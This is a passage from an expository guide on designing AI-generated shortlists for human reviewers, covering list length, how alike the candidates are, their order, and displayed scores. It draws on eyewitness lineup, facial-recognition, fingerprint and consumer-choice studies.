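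The choice of measure adds to the disagreement. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* shows that if memory strength stays constant, a smaller lineup produces a better ROC curve than a larger one. By contrast, simulations in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* found that a single face and a lineup give nearly the same curve when d′ is the same. The ratio of culprit picks to innocent-suspect picks can also mislead, because it rises when people become more reluctant to choose, as *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* explains. This ratio was 2.7 in the three-face lineups above and 3.3 with six faces, but the increase may not mean that people became more accurate.

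Extra wrong candidates reduce correct picks on either account, so someone building an AI shortlist can choose its length without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If reviewers miss the right answer because they divide their attention among too many candidates, more time per candidate should help. If they pick wrong answers more often only because there are more of them, they need better evidence about each candidate, such as test results.

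### Very long lists

Some face-search systems return far more candidates than a police lineup holds. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how the length of the candidate list affects people comparing a target photograph with search results. Both novices and experienced facial reviewers made fewer correct matches and more false ones with lists of 100 images than with shorter lists, and they were slower and less confident. Response times suggested that people who found the right face did so quickly, while those who didn't find it tended to guess, often wrongly.

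Memory for a face can't explain this result, since participants could see the target photograph. The result is therefore a better guide to reviewing AI output than the lineup studies, and the effect is in the same direction. A thesis from Queen's University, *Lineup Size and Number of Cues*, also found that correct identifications declined as lineups grew from 6 people to 24. None of these experiments gives a best length for shortlists of text or code. A reviewer can glance at a hundred faces in a few minutes but can't read a hundred patches in that time, so reading time probably starts to matter at much shorter lengths.

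### Setting the length from pilot data

A designer can measure both sides of the trade-off before choosing the length of a shortlist. This requires a set of cases with known right answers, or at least answers that a careful panel or a test suite has checked.

1. **Measure coverage without any reviewers.** Have the AI rank its candidates for each pilot case and record where the first right one appears. This gives coverage at every length. Final accuracy for people who must choose from the list can't exceed coverage, so any length whose coverage is below the accuracy already achieved with another length is out.

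2. **Test a few lengths on people.** Assign cases at random to lists of, for example, two, three, five and ten candidates. No reviewer should see the same case twice. Keep the cases in which the list contains no right answer, at the rate at which they naturally occur, because reviewers will meet them in practice. The accuracy of the AI's first choice serves as the result for a list of one.

3. **Compare final accuracy directly.** With 400 judgements at each length, the standard error of a difference is about three points. That is enough to detect the weak chooser's drop from 0.74 with two candidates to 0.49 with ten. It can't separate 0.74 from 0.72, which would take several thousand judgements per length. When two lengths are too close to call, the shorter one saves reading time.

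4. **Use the logit rule to fill the gaps, after checking it.** If p is pick accuracy at length k, the chooser's weight is w = p(k − 1)/(1 − p). A pick accuracy of 0.82 with three candidates gives a weight of about 9, which predicts 0.69 with five. If reviewers actually score 0.80 with five, the later candidates are less tempting than the rule assumes, and a longer list may be worth trying.

5. **Look separately at the cases in which the AI's first choice was wrong.** A longer list can help only in these cases. If reviewers rarely find the right answer there, the extra coverage is worth little, however high the overall pick accuracy is.

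6. **Try a variable length if the AI's confidence is informative.** Calibrate prediction sets on one part of the data and test them on another, against a fixed list with the same coverage. If reviewers do no better with them, the fixed list is simpler to run.

7. **Repeat the test when the model or the reviewers change.** A better model raises coverage at short lengths, which usually favours a shorter list, while more skilled reviewers can make use of a longer one.

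## How alike the candidates should be

Two shortlists of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty because some wrong candidates are much harder to tell from the right one than others. Similarity can also make the choice easier, depending on what the candidates have in common.

Suppose someone asks an AI what $10,000 in savings will be worth after five years at 6 percent interest, compounded monthly. The right answer is $13,488.50. The shortlist also includes two wrong answers: $13,382.26, which comes from compounding the interest yearly, and $13,000, which comes from ignoring compounding. All three answers restate the question, show a formula and end with a figure in bold. This shared layout does no harm, because it is unrelated to which answer is right. But the yearly answer also shares most of its method with the right one, so a reader who judges answers by whether the method looks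 sensible may confuse the two.

### Likeness that hurts and likeness that helps

Shen, Colloff and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling face similarity in police lineups*, use a formula from signal detection theory that separates these effects. It covers the simplest case, in which a person must pick one of two candidates. In terms of pick accuracy, it becomes

**pick accuracy = Φ(gap / √(2(1 − ρ)))**

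The gap is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average strength of evidence for right candidates and for wrong ones. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the person's impressions of the two candidates rise and fall together. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

| Gap | Correlation ρ | Pick accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
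| 1 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 92% |

A reader chooses less accurately when a wrong candidate resembles the right one on what matters, because the gap in quality between the two is smaller. Sharing irrelevant features doesn't change this gap, but it makes the reader's errors in judging the two candidates more correlated. For example, a reader who likes bold figures will rate both answers higher if both have them, so the difference between the ratings stays the same. If only one answer has them, the reader's taste adds an error to the comparison.

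In practice, most likeness between candidates both narrows the gap and raises the correlation, as when two answers share a method. Whether the choice gets harder depends on which effect is stronger. In the table, halving the gap from 2 to 1 makes the choice no harder if the correlation rises from 0 to 0.75, but does make it harder if the correlation rises only to 0.5.

### How comparison lets a chooser discount shared features

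In 2014, Wixted and Mickes proposed diagnostic feature detection, a theory of how witnesses use the features of the people in a lineup. A feature is diagnostic if it helps separate the guilty from the innocent. If every man in a lineup has a beard, the beard can't help, even if the witness clearly remembers that the culprit had one.

1. The witness compares each face with a memory of the culprit, feature by feature. Each feature adds some evidence, along with some random error.
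2. Seeing the faces together, the witness notices that certain features are the same on all of them.
3. The witness gives those features little or no weight, which removes their random error from the total.
4. The remaining features decide which face matches best and whether the match is good enough.

*Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this using a simplified face with 20 features, each with five possible settings. The witness describes five features to the police, who choose only people who fit the description. The culprit matches the witness's memory on all 20 features. An innocent person matches on the five described features and, by chance, on about a fifth of the other 15, for a total of about eight.

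Each matching feature contributes 1 unit of evidence on average, and each feature, matching or not, contributes random error with a variance of 1. The culprit's total therefore averages 20 and an innocent person's 8, both with a standard deviation of √20, so d′ is 12/√20, or 2.68. If the witness ignores the five features that everyone shares, the averages fall to 15 and 3. The difference is still 12, but the standard deviation falls to √15, so d′ rises to 3.10. A witness who sees only one face can't do this, because they can't tell which features other plausible suspects would share. The theory could therefore explain the previous section's finding that people discriminate better with a few faces than with one.

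In an earlier experiment that Colloff and colleagues describe, the culprit in a video had a black eye. So did every suspect, guilty or innocent, which meant the black eye couldn't help people tell them apart. In some lineups all the fillers had one too, and in others none did. When only the suspect had a black eye, people picked both guilty and innocent suspects more often and were worse at telling them apart. An AI answer might attract picks in the same way if it is the only one on its list with citations or a confident opening sentence.

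### Fillers who fit the description but otherwise look different

Police in the United States usually choose lineup fillers who look like the suspect, and as many as a third of departments try to make the resemblance as close as possible. This is meant to keep an innocent suspect from standing out. Colloff and colleagues tested almost the opposite approach. They gathered people who fit the witness's description, then chose the ones who looked least like the suspect.

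The model predicts that dissimilar fillers help when the suspect is guilty, because they match the witness's memory on fewer of the 15 undescribed features, so the culprit stands out more. It also predicts, less obviously, that they add no danger when the suspect is innocent. Suppose the culprit has blue eyes, the witness didn't mention them, and eyes come in five equally common colours.

- **Fillers with the same eye colour as the innocent suspect.** The suspect has blue eyes by chance 20 percent of the time, and the fillers then have them too. Otherwise they don't. A filler therefore has blue eyes 20 percent of the time.
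- **Fillers with a different eye colour from the innocent suspect.** If the suspect has blue eyes, the fillers don't. In the other 80 percent of cases, a filler has one of the four remaining colours, and blue is one of them. A filler therefore has blue eyes in a quarter of 80 percent of cases, which is again 20 percent.

How much a filler resembles an innocent suspect doesn't affect how much it resembles the culprit, so the innocent suspect stands out equally with either set of fillers.

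In one experiment, 10,559 people watched a video of a man stealing a laptop and then saw a lineup of six photographs. The fillers, the photographs of people who weren't suspects, came from a pool of 328 prison photographs that fit a general description of the thief. Other participants had rated how closely each one resembled the thief and the innocent suspect, and the researchers divided the pool into thirds by similarity. People picked the thief 52 percent of the time when the fillers came from the most similar third, 61 percent with the middle third and 64 percent with the least similar third. They picked the innocent suspect 5 percent of the time in all three conditions.

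Another experiment, with 9,173 people, used the same procedure except that when the suspect was innocent, the researchers chose fillers by their likeness to the thief instead of the suspect. Police couldn't do this because they don't know what the real culprit looks like, but it tests the theory. Dissimilar fillers resembled the thief less than the innocent suspect did, so the innocent suspect stood out. False picks of that suspect rose from 3 percent with similar fillers to 10 percent with dissimilar ones. *A memory-interference versus the “dud”-effect account of a DRM false memory result* (Jou and Hwang, 2022) uses the term "dud effect" for the general finding that fillers unlike the suspect lead to more false identifications of that suspect.

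Dissimilar fillers also made people worse at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones in this experiment, whereas they had made people better at it in the first. Discounting, in which witnesses ignore features that the suspect shares with the fillers, can explain the reversal. In a worked example by Colloff and colleagues, the model's d′ between guilty and innocent suspects is 2.68 with either kind of filler if witnesses weigh every feature. If they ignore the shared features, it is 3.98 with similar fillers and 3.10 with dissimilar ones. The measured changes in people's ability to tell guilty from innocent suspects were small, and the researchers had to combine three runs of each experiment to detect them. The changes in how often people picked the thief were much clearer.

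### Other evidence on similarity

Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, generated artificial faces that differed in one, two or three of the eyes, nose and mouth. People generally became more accurate as more features varied, though the least varied lineups were more uniform than any that police would use. A second experiment used more realistic lineups and compared fillers matched to a description with fillers matched to the suspect's face. According to Shen and colleagues, people discriminated better with the description-matched fillers, who were less similar to the suspect.

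McKinley and Peterson (2023) did not find this benefit in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness*, a registered report for which they recorded their predictions before collecting data. Software measured facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, on tens of thousands of Florida mugshots. They used these measurements, along with age and estimated race, to calculate how different any two faces were. They then chose fillers at four levels of difference from the suspect, always within the same sex, race and age group. Each of the 406 participants studied 24 faces in groups of four, for one second per face, and saw a lineup for every face.

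People distinguished guilty suspects from innocent ones about equally well at every level of similarity, and if anything slightly better with the most similar fillers. But McKinley and Peterson doubt that their least similar lineups were fair. In a fair six-person lineup where nobody is guilty, about one pick in six should land on the innocent suspect, but in these lineups 30 percent did. The researchers picked suspects at random, so most had fairly typical faces and resembled one another, while the least similar fillers had unusual faces. So an innocent suspect could look more like the studied person than any of the fillers did, as in the second experiment by Colloff and colleagues. Matching fillers to the suspect on age, sex and race may not be enough to stop the suspect from standing out.

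The studies' results are more consistent when every wrong pick counts as an error, as it does on an AI shortlist. The table uses the published counts to compare results for the least and most similar fillers in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Fillers | Culprit present: picked culprit / wrong person | Culprit absent: picked innocent suspect / anyone at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloff and colleagues, fillers matched to suspect | Least similar | 64% / 9% | 5% / 37% |
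| | Most similar | 52% / 20% | 5% / 44% |
| Colloff and colleagues, fillers matched to culprit | Least similar | 62% / 9% | 10% / 33% |
| | Most similar | 49% / 22% | 3% / 47% |
| McKinley and Peterson | Least similar | 80% / 5% | 8% / 26% |
| | Most similar | 73% / 8% | 4% / 29% |

In every experiment, people with the least similar fillers picked the culprit more often and made fewer wrong picks overall. In McKinley and Peterson's data, the difference in wrong picks when the culprit was absent is small and could be due to chance. The dispute over fillers is mainly about whether the wrong picks are fillers or innocent suspects.

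Very close resemblance may cause most of the harm. *Lineup Composition Effects on Eyewitness Identification*, a University of Regina thesis, describes two experiments that used morphing software to control how much the fillers resembled the suspect. People made fewer correct picks with very similar fillers than with moderately similar ones, but did almost equally well when similarity was low or moderately low. In the main experiment by Colloff and colleagues, most of the loss in correct picks also came between the middle third and the most similar third. Someone building a shortlist probably gains more by removing near-copies than by making candidates as different as possible.

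### Do people look past what the candidates share?

If witnesses discount shared features, they might also spend less time looking at them. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* by tracking the eye movements of 100 students. Each student studied 12 faces and then had to pick each one from a lineup of six. In most of the lineups, the researchers copied the eyes, nose or mouth of the studied face onto all the others. In the rest, they edited a feature of each face but kept that face's own version of it.

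Students looked at the edited feature about as much when everyone shared it as when nobody did, and looking at it less was not associated with better accuracy. The experiment therefore found no sign that witnesses discount shared features in the most direct way, by looking at them less. They may still discount them in other ways, for example while weighing the evidence from memory.

Students were also more accurate when the faces shared a feature. Carlson and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, since a shared feature can't help tell the faces apart. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that the copied feature may have looked most natural on the face it came from, which would make the right face stand out for a reason that has little to do with memory. Every lineup contained the right face and students had to pick someone, so the experiment also can't show whether shared features reduce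 false picks. It is weak evidence about how alike the candidates on a list should be.

### Judging candidates singly or against the rest

Similarity also matters when a person decides whether the best candidate is good enough. In the independent-observations model, which earlier sections used for their calculations, the person accepts the strongest candidate if its own strength passes the criterion. In the ensemble model, the person accepts the strongest candidate if its strength exceeds the list's average by enough.

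The table shows three lists of three candidates. The independent-observations model applies a criterion of 1.5 to a candidate's strength, and the ensemble model applies a criterion of 0.8 to the candidate's difference from the average.

| Strengths of the three candidates | Average | Strongest minus average | Independent observations | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Accept | Accept |
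| 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Accept | Reject |
| 1.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Reject | Accept |

Under the ensemble model, the same candidate with a strength of 2.0 passes in one list and fails in another because the other candidates are different. In the last list, a weaker candidate passes because the others are so poor.

Comparing with the average also discounts what the candidates share. Suppose that a feature common to all the candidates in the last list adds 1 to each strength, making them 2.4, 1.1 and 1.0. The strongest candidate now passes the independent-observations criterion, although its difference from the average is still 0.9. As Yang and colleagues explain, the ensemble model therefore predicts better discrimination when the candidates' strengths are more closely correlated.

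Shen and colleagues argue that the filler experiments favour the ensemble model over the independent-observations model, a question earlier research had not settled. The ensemble model predicts that dissimilar fillers improve people's underlying ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, while the independent-observations model predicts no change. Colloff and colleagues found an improvement. This support is not fully independent, because Shen and colleagues fitted the models to Colloff and colleagues' data as well as to new data, and the two teams overlap. McKinley and Peterson accept the argument against the independent-observations model but note that it often fits lineup data about as well as the ensemble model.

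Both models predict that a reviewer who must pick something will pick the strongest candidate. Their predictions differ when the reviewer can reject the list or reports confidence in the pick. Under the ensemble rule, the reviewer judges the strongest candidate by how far it stands out from the others. A police lineup has at most one culprit, so three strong matches are a good reason for doubt. But three strong answers from an AI may all be right, and a reviewer who follows the ensemble rule would then reject a good list or report low confidence in a good answer. Accepting a bad answer is probably the worse mistake. If the AI has produced one mediocre answer and two terrible ones, the mediocre one may look good enough by comparison. A reviewer can guard against this by checking the chosen answer against a fixed standard, such as a test suite, before accepting it.

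### Three effects from research on consumer choice

Under the sharing rule used in earlier sections, a new option takes picks from all the others in proportion to their popularity, no matter how alike the options are. Consumer choice researchers have found three common departures from this rule. The examples below use invented percentages and start with two working code patches, one fast but hard to read and the other slower but clear. Reviewers split evenly between them.

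The **similarity effect** is that, in practice, a new option takes most of its picks from the option it resembles. If the AI adds a near-copy of the fast patch, the sharing rule predicts that each of the three patches will get a third of the picks. With the similarity effect, the split might be 25 percent for each fast patch and 50 percent for the clear one. If the fast approach is the right one, half of the reviewers still choose it, but a team that collects several reviewers' picks and keeps the most popular patch will now keep the clear one. If the near-copy duplicates a wrong answer, the effect helps the designer, because the near-copy takes fewer picks from the right answer than the sharing rule predicts.

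**The attraction effect.** The AI instead adds a patch that is as hard to read as the fast one, with a speed between those of the fast and clear patches. Reviewers have no reason to choose it, since the fast patch is at least as good in every way. But it makes the fast patch look better, and that patch's share of picks might rise from 50 to 60 percent. The sharing rule can't produce this rise, because it only lets a new option take picks away from the others. On an AI shortlist, a clumsy version of a wrong answer could make a more polished version of the same answer more convincing.

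The **compromise effect** is people's tendency to prefer an option more when it lies between two others. Suppose readers split evenly between a 100-word summary and a 200-word summary of the same report. If the AI adds a 300-word summary, the 200-word one becomes the middle option, and readers might choose it twice as often as the 100-word one, even though neither of the original summaries has changed.

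These effects are easiest to demonstrate with options that differ in one or two obvious ways, such as price and quality. Answers and patches differ in many ways, and reviewers may not notice that one option is a worse version of another. The effects also involve preferences, which change more easily than a judgement about whether a program passes its tests. They therefore matter more for preference labels than for questions with a checkable answer.

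### Do people favour the middle of a varied set?

Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether people favour the middle of a style range when choosing from the kind of grid that image generators show. They made posters on eight themes by hand to control the style, which ranged from very plain (−3) to very busy (+3). Fifty people chose their favourite poster from each grid of eight. The varied sets covered the whole range, while the uniform sets stayed between −1 and +1. They shuffled the positions within each grid so that the results wouldn't reflect where a poster appeared.

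People chose one of two designated central posters on 56 percent of trials with varied sets and 34 percent with uniform sets. Random choice would have picked one of them 25 percent of the time. Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of a group's average image, which draws them towards the posters near it. They also say that the compromise effect could explain the result.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that variety leads to more central choices, because the result depends on which posters count as central. As listed, each uniform set contained four posters at the centre of the range, but the researchers counted picks of only two. If the other two were equally popular, people chose a central poster in about 68 percent of uniform trials, compared with 56 percent of varied ones. Random picks would have landed on the centre 50 percent of the time in uniform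 sets and 25 percent in varied sets, so people still favoured the centre more strongly in varied sets relative to chance.

The central posters may also have been better, since very plain or very busy posters may appeal to fewer people. In that case, the 56 percent reflects taste rather than bias. Taste has no right answer, so the experiment can't show that the central posters were worse choices.

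The results could differ for questions with right answers. If an AI gives several estimates of a quantity and its errors scatter around the true value, the middle estimate is a sensible choice. If most of the estimates share a mistake, the right one may be at the edge of the set, and a reviewer drawn to the middle would miss it. Chen and Jiao's study is a reason to look for this problem in AI-written answers, but it doesn't show that the problem occurs there.

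### Choosing candidates for an AI shortlist

In an AI shortlist, the nearest equivalent to the suspect is the AI's first choice. The other candidates would meet the same basic requirements, which correspond to the witness's description, but differ from the first choice in substance. For code, the basic requirements might be that a patch compiles and addresses the right bug, and the differences might be in the algorithm or in how the patch handles bad input.

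The filler experiments suggest that when the AI's first choice is right, reviewers will find it more easily among alternatives that differ from it. If the first choice is wrong, different alternatives are more likely than near-copies to include the right answer. Different alternatives are riskiest when no candidate is right. Colloff and colleagues used an innocent suspect of average resemblance to the thief, but their simulations predict that dissimilar fillers put an innocent suspect who closely resembles the thief in more danger of being identified. An AI's wrong first choice often closely resembles a right answer, which is why the system ranked it first, so very different alternatives may make it stand out.

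The designer can also remove differences between candidates that don't matter. For example, they can use a program to put all the patches into the same code style, or prompt for answers of similar length and layout. By the formula at the start of this section, this should improve the comparison even if the content of the answers stays the same. The designer should be careful with features that might matter, such as citations, which are partly presentation but also let a reader check a claim.

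Reviewers can check text and code in ways that a witness can't check a memory, which could reverse part of this advice. A reviewer who sees that two patches differ by only one line can work out what that line does and write a test for it. Near-identical candidates may then be easier to choose between than very different ones, if the reviewer can see the difference and check it. In the savings example, a reader who notices that the answers differ only in using monthly or yearly compounding can settle it in seconds by looking back at the question. A reader who sees only two long answers with slightly different totals may just guess. The filler experiments can't show how often each of these happens, so separate experiments with reviewers of text or code are needed.

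Such a test can compare two lists of the same length for the same cases. One contains the AI's highest-scored candidates, and the other skips any candidate too close to one already chosen. The second list may have lower coverage, because it sometimes skips a high-scoring answer that was right. If coverage falls from 0.88 to 0.86 but pick accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.88, final accuracy improves from 0.72 to 0.76. Cases with no right answer are especially important in this test, because that is where a varied list is most likely to mislead reviewers.

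## What order to use and whether to show the AI's scores

After an AI system chooses its candidates, the designer must decide what order to list them in and whether to show the AI's scores beside them. The obvious order is from the highest score to the lowest. If people then usually pick the first candidate, that may be because the ranking is good or because they have stopped checking it.

### Why people pick the first candidate

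Suppose reviewers choose among four AI-written answers and pick the first in 64 percent of cases. This could be because the AI put the best answer first, because reviewers read the first answer closely and skim the others, or because they take first place as the AI's advice and give that answer extra credit. The last two causes produce position effects, which are changes in how often people pick a candidate due only to its place in the list.

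Records of normal use can't separate these explanations, because the AI's favourite always comes first. When that answer is right, a reviewer who compared all four answers and a reviewer who read only the first both pick it, so their records look the same. Adjusting for the AI's score doesn't help, because the score determines the order. The closest these records come to a fair test is when two answers have nearly equal scores and a tiny difference decides which comes first.

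An experimenter can break the link between an answer's place and its quality by shuffling the list. The best answer is then equally likely to be in any place, so if place has no effect, reviewers should pick the first of four answers 25 percent of the time. To test whether reviewers favor the first answer because it gets more attention or because they take the order as advice, the experimenter can also vary what they believe about the order, as in this table of invented results.

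| Actual order | What reviewers believe | Picks of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ranking | The AI ranked the list | 64% |
| Shuffled | The AI ranked the list | 40% |
| Shuffled | The order is random | 30% |

Reviewers who know that the order is random have no reason to treat first place as advice, so attention accounts for the 5 points above 25 percent. Believing that the AI ranked the list adds another 10 points. Some of those 10 may also come from attention, because a reviewer who trusts the ranking may stop reading sooner. The other 24 points are roughly the effect of quality, although the effects may not simply add together.

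Eye tracking can help separate the effects of attention and trust. An experimenter could secretly swap the top two results of a web search and record what each user looks at. Someone who never looks at the second result can't have compared the two. But if people who read both still favour whichever is on top, they are giving weight to its position.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

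Police often search for a crime-scene fingerprint with an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns a ranked list of similar prints from a database. An examiner then decides which of them, if any, matches. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the ranking affects that decision. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 AFIS lists as part of their normal casework and controlled where the matching print appeared. Each list required 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

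*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) appears to be an earlier report on the same study. In it, Dror and Wertheim explain that only some lists contained the matching print, which they put first, last or close to one end.

The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it, especially when they spent less time on the comparison. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to have chosen a print near the top, sometimes even though the right print was further down the same list. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), summarizing the study in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, add that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

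Because the researchers chose the position of the matching print, its quality can't explain the effect. It is harder to tell whether examiners paid more attention to the top of the list or treated the ranking as advice. In real searches, most matches that AFIS finds are at the top, so examiners have good reason to expect a match there. But the AFIS scores of the matching prints didn't affect the examiners, as they might have if the examiners had been following the system's advice closely. This slightly favors attention as the explanation, although a rank is easier to interpret than a raw score.

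Stopping early would by itself produce the same pattern. Suppose reviewer A from earlier sections, with a discriminability (d′) of 2 and a criterion of 1, reads three answers from top to bottom and accepts the first one that passes the criterion. If none passes, A picks the most convincing one. A picks the right answer 92 percent of the time when it is first, 78 percent when it is second and 67 percent when it is third. A's wrong picks also tend to be nearer the top, even though A ignores rank when judging each answer.

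The fingerprint study is good evidence that position effects can persist despite training and experience, since the participants were working examiners doing their usual job. Reviewers of text or code could be more vulnerable, because reading a fourth patch takes longer than glancing at a fourth print. They could also be less vulnerable if they run tests on every patch, because fatigue doesn't affect test results.

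### Scores beside innocent faces

Stewart and Kukucka measured people's impressions of candidates separately from their final picks. They asked 149 people recruited online to act as facial examiners. Each participant saw a surveillance image of a robber and three faces that a face-recognition program had supposedly found, none of which was the robber's. The researchers had randomly assigned the faces "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then picked one or said that none matched.

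| Score beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The shares count only the 110 people who picked someone. Faces with higher scores got higher similarity ratings, with the top-scored and bottom-scored faces about one point apart, but the picks were split almost evenly among the faces. A later section discusses how often people pick someone when every candidate is wrong.

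The experiment can't show whether the scores caused the difference in ratings. The researchers shuffled the faces, but the first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. People may have given the first face they rated a higher rating regardless of its score. Shuffling the scores independently of position would have separated the two effects.

The even split of picks also doesn't rule out a real advantage of several percentage points for the top-scored face. With 110 people, the 95 percent interval for its share of picks runs from about 26 to 43 percent. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the details beside the faces. When asked at the end which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes.

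A second task gave nearly the opposite result. Participants compared another robber with the faces of three other innocent men, each shown with a randomly assigned biographical detail instead of a score. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51 percent chose the man linked to similar crimes, 26 percent the one who had been in prison and 23 percent the Coast Guard veteran. The similarity ratings differed much less, at 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14. Here the researchers kept the faces in a fixed order and shuffled the details among them, so position can't explain the result.

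Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number. But the tasks also differed in the race of the men shown, and most participants were white. People find it harder to tell apart faces of another race, and background information tends to have more influence on hard judgements. An AI shortlist can also carry background information, such as the name of the model that wrote each answer. The designer can safely leave out any such information that isn't evidence of whether the answer is right.

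### How a stated verdict shifts the criterion

A system can also go beyond a score and give a verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how a verdict affects people's discriminability and criterion. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with pairs of faces and excluded 33 who got easy pairs of celebrities wrong. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" that they belonged to the same person.

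One group judged the pairs without help. The others saw a "same person" or "different people" label on each pair, and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had made that decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the "same" label and half saw the "different" label, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

| Label on the pair | Called "same" when it was the same person | Called "same" when it wasn't | d′ | Criterion |
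|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

On this scale, a criterion of 0 is neutral and a higher one is stricter. The labels clearly moved the criterion. They had no clear effect on d′, although it was lower with the "same" label, so there may have been a small loss. Volunteers seem to have seen the faces about as well as before but needed less evidence to agree with the label. Howard and colleagues reject earlier researchers' proposal that the labels draw attention away from the faces.

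The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although 18 percent of those asked said they didn't trust other people to identify someone and only 8 percent said the same of computers. Designers therefore can't assume that sceptical reviewers will resist a label's influence.

The shift in criterion can be reasonable, because people should need less evidence to agree with an algorithm that is usually right than to disagree with it. The volunteers' responses also suggest that people may gain little from accurate labels. If the labels had been right 95 percent of the time, half of the pairs had shown the same person, and volunteers had responded to each label as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would have risen by only about two points, from 75 to 77 percent. The algorithm alone would have scored 95 percent. People who had seen the algorithm succeed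 would probably have followed it more closely, but they would then have caught fewer of its errors.

The experiment used single pairs, so it shows how a verdict affects whether someone accepts one candidate, not how they choose among several. The closest equivalent for text or code is a label such as "likely correct" on an AI's answer. Such a label could make reviewers accept weaker answers even if they read them just as carefully.

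### When option 1 is always the right answer

Data on AI-assisted reviewers can seem to show a position effect that isn't there. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people from an online panel questions from several datasets, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. People picked option 1 on 38.2 percent of GPQA questions but 20.9 percent of multiple-choice questions from the other datasets. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and Xu and colleagues interpret it as a bias towards the first option.

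But option 1 was the right answer to every GPQA question in the experiment, because the dataset stores the right answer first and the researchers shuffled the options for the other datasets but not for this one. The 38.2 percent is therefore people's accuracy on GPQA. If people knew or looked up the answer to 18 percent of the questions and guessed evenly on the rest, they would pick option 1 about 38 percent of the time with no position effect. The same figure could also come from people who knew none of the answers but strongly preferred option 1, or from any mixture of the two.

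The comparison figure is also flawed, because the share of picks that option 1 should get by chance varies across the other questions, which had between 2 and 11 options.

In the same study, some people saw the AI model GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. On some of these questions, most people answered wrongly even though one of the suggestions was right. Among the science and reasoning questions in this group, the right suggestion was often the second one, and Xu and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the first. That may be true, but there were only seven such questions. The model also probably listed the answer it rated more likely first, and people may have chosen a wrong answer for the same reasons that the model rated it highly. Swapping the two suggestions for half of the participants would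 have shown whether the order mattered.

Position can also affect an AI's own ranking. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a language model choose among four fixed candidate answers and found that changing their order changed its choice. If a system uses such a model to build its ranking, reading order alone can put a candidate first, where people pick it more often. Averaging the model's results over several orders should reduce this problem, but it takes more computation.

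### What the AI's order is worth

Before removing the AI's order, a designer should know how much useful information it contains. The table below uses the hypothetical AI from the section on set size, which ranks the right answer first in 70 percent of cases, second in 12 percent and third in 6 percent. It shows the final accuracy of three kinds of reader, each given a list of three and required to pick an answer. All three have a d′ of 2, and the reader who stops early uses a criterion of 1.

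| How the reader chooses | AI's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first convincing answer | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Reads all three and ignores the order | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Reads all three and gives the order the right weight | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The reader who stops early does slightly better with the AI's order than a careful reader who ignores the order, because the AI puts the most likely answer where the first reader looks first. If the designer shuffles the list, the accuracy of the reader who stops early drops to 0.70, the same as the AI alone.

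The most accurate reader combines both sources. For this reader, the AI's first choice gets a head start over its second of

**ln(0.70 / 0.12) / d′ = 1.76 / 2 = 0.88**

standard deviations of evidence. The second answer has to be more convincing than the first by at least that much before this reader prefers it. The head start over the third answer is 1.23. A reader with a lower d′ should give the AI's order more weight, since their own impressions are less reliable.

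Few people could do this sum in their heads. The figures also hold only if the reader's impressions are independent of the AI's errors. If the same features mislead both, the AI's order adds less information than it seems to, and a reader who uses it counts some of the evidence twice. Donahue and colleagues' result on anchoring is the extreme case, in which the person starts from the AI's order and the two together do worse than the AI alone.

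### Shuffling, hiding and delaying

Shuffling the list stops any one candidate from benefiting systematically from its place. Reviewers may still favour whichever candidate comes first, but their errors will vary from list to list instead of repeating the AI's. Shuffling mainly disadvantages reviewers who don't read to the end, especially when the list is long. For a long list that nobody will finish, the AI's order is probably better. A compromise is to shuffle only candidates with nearly equal scores, since their order carries little information anyway. Shuffling a small random share of lists also lets a team estimate how much position affects its reviewers' choices, which the section on measurement covers.

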